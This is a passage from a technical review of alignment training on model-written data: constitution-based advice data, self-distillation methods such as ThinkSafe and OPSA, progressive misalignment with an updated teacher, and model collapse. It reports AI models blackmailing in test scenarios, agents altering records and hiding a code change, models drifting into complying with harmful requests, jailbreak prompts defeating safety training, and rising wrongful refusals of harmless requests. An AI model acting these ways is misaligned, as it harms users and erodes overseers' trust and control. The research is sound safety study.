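Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data was so efficient because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. A thousand scenarios in which an assistant declines to sabotage a rival teach much the same lesson. Advice on copyright disputes and power grids applies many principles to many situations, and a model might use those principles when it has to act by itself.

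The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject, because the advice answers also went through the final rewrite, which wasn't part of the procedure described for the test-like ones. Without that rewrite, advice did far worse than 30 million tokens of test-like data written under instructions. So advice isn't an efficient subject in itself, and much of the advantage may come from better-written answers. Rewriting the test-like answers the same way would show how much.

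The ratio of 28 to 1 also makes the gap look larger than it is. The first 30 million tokens of test-like data had already brought the rate down to about 3%, and the next 55 million lowered it by only about 2 percentage points. It is hard to measure whether one dataset is better than another when the rates are near zero.

A study of smaller models supports the idea that the constitution's content matters. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write advice and stories based on Claude's constitution, then used a nearly identical pipeline to write a second set based on a handbook about careful work, which said nothing about values. They used each set to train small add-ons for several open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The constitution data made the main model, Qwen3.5-4B, harder to trick into harmful answers and almost stopped it from leaking embarrassing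 information in a simulated office. The handbook data made it easier to trick, so the pipeline alone doesn't produce the benefit.

The strongest version of the method, which subtracts the effect of the handbook data from that of the constitution data, also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. A much stronger model wrote all the data, so this isn't self-alignment, but it suggests that a small model can learn from constitutional data it might be unable to write.

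### Held-out audits

An audit of behaviour outside the three tests gives the better reason to prefer the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, on their experimental models. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall, ahead of those trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve the held-out assessment at all. Judged only by the three tests, the 85-million-token model and the advice model would have seemed about equally safe.

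Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

The audit also covers only the situations its designers include. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes new simulated workplaces in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

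Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the gains from such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how durable this kind of training is in an invented setting where a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

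The documents also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The same model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' advice to combine explanations with demonstrations. But a few bad demonstrations could undo the explanations, and talking to the model wouldn't have revealed the change. When Baines and colleagues asked both versions about the charter, the version that had switched to profit endorsed the charter about as often as the version that still followed it.

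## Self-distillation and safety: fixed teachers and updated teachers

Most of the loops described so far train a model on finished answers. Self-distillation can also use the model's token probabilities. The teacher is a copy of the same model that sees the prompt plus extra context, such as demonstrations, an instruction or a user's feedback. The student sees only the prompt and learns to match the teacher, as in context distillation.

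Developers can freeze the teacher or update it as the student learns. Frozen teachers have made several models much safer. In an experiment from October 2026, a teacher updated after every answer made two mostly safe models comply with nearly every harmful request.

### The loss

The loss again uses the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. For each possible next token $v$, the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these using the first set as weights:

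$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's email. With demonstrations in its prompt, the teacher gives 90% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins to help. The student gives 50% to each. The divergence depends on whose probabilities come first. It is 0.37 with the teacher's first and 0.51 with the student's first.

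Let $\theta$ be the student's weights, $\phi$ the teacher's and $c$ the extra context. In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes the answer $y$ and the student learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token:

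$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the student starts its answer about the email with "Sure", on-policy training shows it how the teacher would continue from there. Off-policy training rarely does, because the teacher seldom starts that way. Some methods reverse the order of the divergence or mix the two orders. In every case, a training step changes only $\theta$. If it could also change the teacher, the teacher might learn to ignore the context.

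The bootstrapping loop fine-tunes the student on answers written with demonstrations. This is off-policy self-distillation that uses only the sampled tokens rather than the teacher's full probabilities. Averaged over many samples, it pushes the student in the same direction as the full probabilities would. The loop updates its teacher once per round.

### ThinkSafe: filtered answers from a frozen model

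Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and training them to reason better can make them less safe. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to restore safety using only text the model itself generated.

A frozen copy of the model answers harmful and harmless prompts from an existing collection. Each harmful prompt follows an instruction that identifies it as harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model answers the harmless prompts without an instruction, which helps preserve its other abilities. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, then removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. This is a single off-policy pass, much like the first round of a bootstrapping loop, but with an instruction in place of demonstrations.

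Lee and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, while its average reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. The smallest models were still far from safe. Qwen3-0.6B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.4% to 40.4%, and its reasoning score dropped by about 1 point.

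Most of the benefit came from the instruction. In one comparison, the researchers left it out, sampled five answers to each prompt, and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. After this training, Qwen3-8B's rates of harmful answers and wrongly refused harmless requests averaged 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% with the instruction. The strict filter explains part of this failure. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), so the training set consists mostly of prompts the model already handled well.

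Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer a model's own answers. Suppose the filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's answers to a prompt. Let $p_0$ be the model's original distribution of answers, $p_0^+$ the same distribution with the rejected answers removed, and $r$ any distribution containing only accepted answers. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0^+)$$

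The first term on the right is the same for every $r$, and the second is zero only when $r$ equals $p_0^+$. The model's own filtered answers are therefore the smallest change that satisfies the filter. The refusal instruction moves the answers somewhat away from this ideal, and a small change in probabilities doesn't guarantee a small change in test scores. Still, the argument is consistent with an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after it trained on answers from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model of similar size.

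### OPSA: a frozen teacher that corrects the student's answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the procedure on-policy in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. In their method, OPSA, the student answers each prompt, and a frozen copy of the student, given extra context, supplies target probabilities for each token of the answer. The extra context is an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and not to refuse if it is harmless.

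Fu and colleagues chose the context for harmful prompts by measuring how often it changed the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. For Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction did this for 11% of requests and a strict one for 77.5%. After training on a small set of prompts with the mild instruction, the model gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% after training with the strict one. The student's safety therefore depended heavily on how well the context worked before training. They write that stronger instructions did not increase wrongful refusals, but their appendix shows these refusals rising from 0.3% to 23.5% on one set of harmless prompts.

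For the main comparison, ThinkSafe was retrained on the same prompts, this time with all of the model's weights updated. The table shows percentages, averaged over three tests for harmful answers, two for wrongful refusals and five for reasoning.

| Model | Harmful: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Wrongful refusals: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
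| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Both methods made every model much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, which all five models refused less than 2% of the time before training. Llama Guard filtered ThinkSafe's data and judged the harmful answers in both papers, so the models may have learned to satisfy that classifier in ways that don't reflect safety.

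After OPSA, the models were still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Writing the opening words of a harmful answer and having the model continue never worked on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. But for 61.6% of the harmful requests, at least one prompt from a list that people wrote to get around safety training worked on Qwen3-8B. An attack that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

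In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran ThinkSafe and OPSA on three models and also found large safety gains, but no clear advantage for OPSA in reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe scored 74.1% on reasoning and OPSA 73.6%, compared with 74.7% before training. The researchers used each method's official settings, so ThinkSafe trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, which may have preserved more of the model's ability.

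On-policy training also takes longer. When Lee and colleagues tested a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B, it took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe. The resulting model was slightly safer and scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning. Both their paper and Fu and colleagues' leave testing repeated rounds with a new teacher to future work.

### Progressive misalignment with an updated teacher

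*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) started with Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful prompts that both models answered safely. At each step, the model answered one prompt and trained on that answer, and the updated model became the teacher for the next step.

The extra context was a short cue with no useful information, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". In off-policy training, the teacher saw the cue before it wrote the answer. In on-policy training, the cue came after the student's answer, like a user's reaction, and the teacher recalculated the probabilities of the answer with the cue included. Neither cue made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests.

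The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that doesn't include the training prompts. The table shows the percentage of questions the models complied with.

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 26 |
| "Excellent", off-policy | 97 | 94 |
| Simulated user, off-policy (highest) | 64 | – |
| Simulated user, on-policy (highest) | 55 | – |
| Selected harmless prompts, off-policy | 83 | 70 |
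| Selected harmless prompts, on-policy | 53 | 70 |

The owl cue had a similarly strong effect, reaching 89% for Phi-4. On-policy training usually had a weaker effect, although Qwen3 still reached 73% with the owl cue. Off-policy training also changed the models quickly. The models in the second row had gone through the 20 prompts only six times for Qwen3 (120 training steps) and four times for Phi-4 (80 steps).

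As a control, the researchers used the cue "Do not help with my request". With the same updated teacher, compliance fell or stayed about the same, so updating the teacher is not enough to make a model unsafe. The outcome depends on the context.

The misaligned models' scores on school mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the misalignment.

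SORRY-Bench counts each answer as either compliance or refusal, so it doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. A second test, StrongREJECT, does measure this, and its scores often rose less. After off-policy training on selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of the SORRY-Bench questions but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, up from about 11%.

#### Simulated users

Fixed cues are artificial, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had Qwen3 8B play a friendly user, either an enthusiastic learner or someone who cared about practical usefulness. Both were instructed to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. In the on-policy runs, the user started by praising the model for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%.

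The feedback was less neutral than it looks. The simulated user had to respond positively to whatever the model wrote, so it also praised unsafe answers once they began to appear. In the off-policy runs, the user asked for clear, useful explanations before the model answered, which may encourage a model to explain instead of refusing. Neither problem applies to the owl cue, which produced a larger effect.

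#### Larger models changed more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy "Excellent" run on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The effect grew steadily with size. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, so a cue changes the teacher's predictions more and gives the student more to learn. The small models also started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase.

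This reverses a pattern from earlier sections, where larger models usually gained more from self-training and smaller ones degraded more. Responding strongly to context helps a model when the context is good, as with ISARA's demonstrations, but it could also make the model more sensitive to an irrelevant cue.

#### The choice of checkpoint

With enough training, the models stopped writing usable text. Some echoed the feedback over and over, a known problem in models trained repeatedly on their own output. The researchers therefore discarded every checkpoint at which more than 5% of the answers were degenerate. Of the remaining checkpoints, they reported the one with the highest combined misalignment on a validation set.

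The figures of 97% and 94% therefore describe the worst usable point of each run. Stopping earlier would have produced a safer model, and further training would eventually have broken it. Choosing the worst usable checkpoint doesn't account for the effect, because ordinary variation between checkpoints would hardly raise compliance from 31% to 97%, and the researchers saw misalignment build up over successive passes.

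### Small shifts in the first words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the first few words of an answer. The student learns this change and becomes the next teacher, and the same cue shifts its probabilities again.

In an invented example, 1% of a model's answers to harmful requests open with something other than a refusal, and a cue multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.5. With a frozen teacher, the student's rate can rise to at most about 1.5%. If the teacher is updated each time the student catches up, and the cue keeps the same effect, the rate reaches about 37% after ten updates.

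To test the idea, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models at each position in the answer. The divergence grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects these first few tokens. Fu and colleagues found a matching pattern in OPSA, where the safety context changed the teacher's predictions most within the first ten tokens, particularly at words such as "Sure" and "Here".

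Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a few tokens matter. Their method, EOPSA, trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal or thinking about risk. On Qwen3-1.7B, this used about 7 tokens per answer, compared with 654 for ordinary on-policy self-distillation. The model avoided harmful answers to 91.2% of requests, compared with 83.5% with ordinary self-distillation, and kept slightly more of its reasoning ability.

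The divergence measurements fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because a model that switches from refusing to complying will change its first words whatever the cause. The direction of the change is also puzzling. The cues initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so amplifying that effect should have produced a model that refused as often as before, or more. Perhaps the cues shifted probability away from stock refusals and towards gentler openings, which later turned into compliance.

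Phi-4's original answers make this more plausible. Qwen3 flatly refused 19 of the 20 training prompts, but Phi-4 often changed the subject. When asked how to hack into someone's account, it began with "I can help you" and explained how to secure one's own. After such an opening, a fairly small change could lead to a harmful answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned each model directly on its own first 20 answers, compliance fell slightly, so the wording of those answers can't explain the effect without the repeated updates.

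### Harmless prompts and hidden traits

In early trials, random harmless prompts did not make the models misaligned. The harmless prompts in the table came from a search for ones that would, so ordinary training data might be much less dangerous than the table suggests.

The boundary is not very clear, though. The researchers also picked the 20 harmless prompts that their method rated least risky. Qwen3 became slightly safer after training on these, but Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 55% with off-policy training and to 47% with on-policy training. Adding random harmless prompts to the harmful ones also gave inconsistent protection. With 15 harmless and 5 harmful prompts, Qwen3's compliance fell to 14% with on-policy training but rose to 72% with off-policy training. The researchers trained on each mixture only once, so chance may explain some of the variation.

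A safety filter like ThinkSafe's could catch the problem if the training prompts include harmful requests, because the model's unsafe answers would show up in its own training data. If the prompts are all harmless, the filter would have no unsafe answers to find, so a developer would have to test the model regularly on harmful requests that it doesn't train on.

Generated data can also carry a trait unrelated to its content, which Cloud, Le and colleagues call subliminal learning in a 2026 *Nature* paper. A teacher model with a preference for owls can pass it to a student through number sequences or code. The teacher must already have the trait, whereas Qwen3 and Phi-4 became unsafe only as training went on. Both effects could plausibly occur in a bootstrapping loop. If one round produced a model with an unwanted trait, its harmless-looking answers might pass the trait to the next model,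 and reading the data would not reveal it.

### Does freezing the teacher explain the difference?

ThinkSafe and OPSA froze the teacher and made models safer, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated it and made models less safe. But the studies also differed in other ways. The frozen teachers had an instruction to refuse in their context, while the updated teachers had an irrelevant cue. ThinkSafe and OPSA drew on a collection of about 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20. ThinkSafe also filtered its answers.

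In a closer comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy "Excellent" run with the teacher frozen at its original weights, and compliance did not rise. This is good evidence that updating the teacher was necessary in that setting. However, the frozen teacher also supplied the same 20 safe answers throughout, while the updated teacher kept writing new ones. Having a frozen teacher write a fresh answer at every step would separate the two changes. The researchers also tried only one cue and did not run an on-policy version.

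A frozen teacher should be safer because, on the training prompts, the student can at best match the original model with the cue in its prompt, and that model refuses. This limit doesn't hold when the teacher is updated.

The same lack of a limit can also increase safety. On Qwen3-1.7B, Liu and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with one whose weights they replaced with the student's every 100 steps of a 200-step run. Both teachers had a context that required them to refuse harmful requests. Updating the teacher raised the share of harmful requests that the student handled safely from 83.5% to 91.6%, but lowered the student's average reasoning score from 60.5% to 55.4%, with losses on all four tests. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the student wrongly refused harmless requests in this comparison, so some of the safety gain may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

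These results suggest that updating the teacher amplifies the effects of the context, including unintended ones. This is mildly encouraging for bootstrapping from seed examples, because good demonstrations are more like a safety instruction than a remark about owls, in that they push the model towards the intended behaviour. A bootstrapping loop also updates its teacher far less often, usually two to ten times, with hundreds or thousands of answers between updates. But no one has run Abdel Sadek and colleagues' procedure with good demonstrations as the context, and demonstrations have side effects too. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* showed this when stock refusals spread.

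Freezing the teacher can also worsen results. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared teachers for learning new skills, a frozen teacher kept training stable but gave worse results because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. Training diverged when the current student was the teacher, and a moving average of the student's weights worked best. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Even a slow moving average shortened the model's answers and hurt its performance more than a frozen teacher did. They think the student learned to sound more confident, and the updated teacher then taught it to sound even more so.

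Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, varied when the teacher was updated while training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. When it was updated at every step, answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and the run had to stop. After 100 steps, the student scored 0.697 with a frozen teacher and 0.755 with a teacher updated every 50 steps. But in a longer run with updates every 50 steps, the score fell to zero at step 189. The researchers believe that an update copied the student's weights into the teacher while the student was drifting, and that the teacher then reinforced the drift. At fixed points in training, *Step-On-Feet Tuning* and I-SHEEP also replace the model that writes the answers.

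The August 2026 review *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that no one has yet systematically compared frozen and updated teachers given the same extra context. Guo, Bi and colleagues propose updating the teacher only when the student's reward has risen and the length of its answers has not become erratic. With this rule, their model reached 0.806 after 300 steps and only three teacher updates. An alignment loop could use a similar rule, but it would also need a safety test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models kept their mathematics and instruction-following scores while becoming unsafe, so they might have qualified as teachers under a rule that checked only ability and answer length.

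## Controlled experiments on repeated training with model-written text

In an alignment loop, the prompts, demonstrations, filter and weights can all change from round to round, so a decline in quality is hard to trace to one cause. Other researchers have studied a simpler loop, in which each model trains on text that the previous model wrote, without demonstrations and usually without a filter.

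### Fitting a normal distribution repeatedly

The simplest case needs no language model. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw $n$ numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from it. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. The loss compounds:

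$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 64$, the number of seeds in ISARA, about 85% of the variance remains after ten rounds and half remains after 44. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original mean equals the variance lost so far. After ten rounds, it has typically moved about 0.38 of the original standard deviation.

Individual runs differ widely from the average. After ten rounds, about two-thirds of runs have between 40% and 130% of the original variance, so a single run could easily show no decline.

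Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias in the variance estimate. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but only because the variance grows a great deal in a few of them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, identifies two ways to prevent this, either increasing the amount of data fast enough from round to round or keeping the earlier data in the training set.

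### Keeping all earlier data

Suppose that each round adds $n$ new numbers and fits the distribution to everything collected so far. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derived the expected variance for this case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

In round $k$, the new numbers make up only $1/k$ of the data, so their sampling error moves the mean by $1/k$ as much and removes $1/k^2$ as much variance. With $n = 64$, the first round loses 1/64 of the variance, as before, but the tenth loses only 1/6,400. Over many rounds, the fraction of the original variance that remains converges to $\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})/(\pi/\sqrt{n})$, which is 97.4% for $n = 64$.

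Keeping the old numbers also gives each fit more data. To separate the effect of keeping old numbers from the effect of a larger sample, the middle row of the table shows a loop that discards all old numbers but draws $64k$ new ones in round $k$, matching the sample size in the last row.

| Data in round $k$ | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 64 new numbers | 85.4% | 20.7% |
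| $64k$ new numbers | 95.5% | 92.2% |
| 64 new numbers and all earlier ones | 97.6% | 97.5% |

Over ten rounds, most of the benefit comes from the larger sample. Keeping the old data matters more over many rounds, because the loss stops growing only if that data is kept.

### Replacing and accumulating text

Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment made the problem widely known. In the 2023 preprint, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, and then fine-tuned successive models on generated text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary of the results, perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly generated text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some passages that the first model would never have produced.

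Shumailov and colleagues attribute such decline to three sources of error: finite samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training. The normal distribution example has only the first, because the fit is exact and a normal distribution can represent any other normal distribution. A language model has all three, so it can decline much faster than the formula predicts.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data each round with accumulating it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The researchers trained the next model from scratch on either the new dataset alone or all the datasets so far, including the original.

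The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, generating at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 design, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
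| Llama 2 design, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacing the earlier data each round made every model worse, and sampling at a low temperature made the decline far worse. By round ten, the 9-million-parameter model's loss was 2.91 at temperature 1 and 9.85 at temperature 0.3. When the researchers kept all the data, every model improved slightly, though this may be because the larger dataset meant more training steps.

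They also ran the size-matched control on the smallest model, discarding the old data but generating more new text. Its loss in round four was 2.18, so the larger sample removed only about a third of the gap between 2.39 and 1.74. In the normal example, by contrast, size explained most of the gap over ten rounds. The larger sample probably helped less here because generating more text reduces sampling error but not the other two errors.

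For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if each round's data is added to the earlier data, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times that of the first model. If the new data replaces the earlier data, the error is ten times that of the first model after ten rounds and keeps growing. Their experiment with generated faces matched the theory less closely, as the error still rose slowly when all the data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

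Kazdan and colleagues studied a setting closer to alignment, fine-tuning Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 instructions with answers. Over ten rounds, all three models got worse when new answers replaced the old data, but none did when new answers were added to it.

They also tested a compromise in which the pool of data grows but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. The error was higher than with full accumulation but usually levelled off. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) found similar results in simulations of 100 generations, though it was unclear from its plot whether the error had stopped growing or was still rising very slowly.

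### The dispute over model collapse

In a March 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that popular warnings about model collapse are overstated and blame much of the disagreement on competing definitions of the term. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that the OPT-125M result is collapse under the definition that counts invented material, but not under the one that requires error to grow without limit.

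Dohmatob and colleagues take the opposing view. The position paper quotes them as writing that collapse "cannot generally be mitigated by simple adjustments" unless almost all the synthetic data is eventually removed. Xie and Hu (2026) similarly write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovering from it is nearly impossible.

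The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the regression example, accumulating data causes a lasting increase in error, but the error is never more than 64% higher than the first model's. The claim about recovery is harder to apply to an alignment loop, because a developer who has saved the base model and the seed examples can start again.

The speed of collapse also matters, and Schaeffer and colleagues make their strongest argument about it. They consider a model that reproduces the proportions in its training data. If each round draws $D$ examples from $N$ equally common kinds, only one kind will remain after about $D\log N$ rounds. With 500 answers of ten kinds, that is more than 1,000 rounds. With internet-scale data, the number of rounds far exceeds the number of models that people will train.

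Rare kinds disappear much sooner. In the earlier example, one answer in 200 mentions a crisis line. If each model trains only on the newest batch of 500 answers and reproduces that batch's proportions exactly, the chance that crisis-line answers are gone after ten rounds is about 65%. Overall variety, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds, falls by only about 2% over the same ten rounds, so this measure would barely show the loss.

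In their position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to grow catastrophically while real data accumulates, but they do expect future models to lose some rare cases. They say nobody knows how many. They acknowledge that their forecast concerns the initial training of large models, and that critics may object that it ignores other settings.

### What changes in the text

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, looked at which features of language grow and which shrink during self-training. The paper, posted in May, used five base models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and was then trained further on those texts alone.

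Liu rated 17 features by how many layers of grammar they require, from 0 for a freely inserted word to 3 for a construction that links the mood of one clause to another. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2.

| Feature | Depth | Change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
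| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctive | 3 | −53% |

Across all five models, deeper features declined faster, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between depth and rate of decline. A feature's initial frequency predicted its decline less well, with a correlation of 0.23, which is evidence against the idea that rare features simply vanish first. Fine-tuning on human text did not produce this pattern. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which could be due to chance.

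The evidence for uneven change is stronger than the evidence for Liu's explanation of it. The depth ratings are debatable, since "walked" and "went" have the same function in a sentence but different ratings. The overall correlation remained, however, when Liu moved irregular verbs to depth 1. Exclamation marks almost disappeared even though they need no grammar. Some broader measures rose, including the number of embedded clauses per sentence, which increased by 33%. Longer sentences could produce that rise even as individual constructions became rarer per word.

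Srivastava found another case of conflicting measures. When GPT-2 trained on its own text at a temperature of 1, the share of distinct words within 100-word passages rose from 0.746 to 0.841, while the total vocabulary fell by 43%. Fine-tuning on human text could also shrink the vocabulary and spread usage more evenly, even as the model got better at predicting real text. A change in diversity alone therefore can't show that a model is getting worse.

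### The same random numbers in every round

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one very fast form of collapse to a software setting. A program that samples text needs random numbers, which it can generate from a starting value called a random seed (unrelated to the seed examples). Reusing a random seed produces the same numbers.

vLLM is a common tool for running language models. For each possible next token $v$, it draws a random number $q_v$ and outputs the token with the largest ratio $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. This gives the right probabilities for any single answer. But if a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every answer gets the same draws for its first token, the same draws for its second, and so on. A token that happens to get a small $q_v$ is then chosen in many unrelated answers.

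A token with probability $p$ and draw $x$ is chosen with probability $e^{-x(1-p)/p}$. If $p$ is 10% and $x$ is 0.1, the token is chosen in about 41% of answers instead of 10%. If the next model learns that proportion and is sampled with the same draws, the share rises to 86%, and then to 98% in the round after. With new draws each time, the second model would still use the token too often, but the token's share would have no tendency to keep rising.

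Liu and Han tested this on base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds. That share started at 0.98 or above in every case.

| Random seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
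|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole batch, repeated every round | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Same for the whole batch, new every round | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Different for each answer, repeated every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different for each answer, new every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The collapse happened only when answers shared the same random draws and those draws were repeated every round. Seven models from five families collapsed in that setting, but none did when each answer had its own seed. The collapse also affected the weights. When the researchers gave the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B separate seeds, it regained most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

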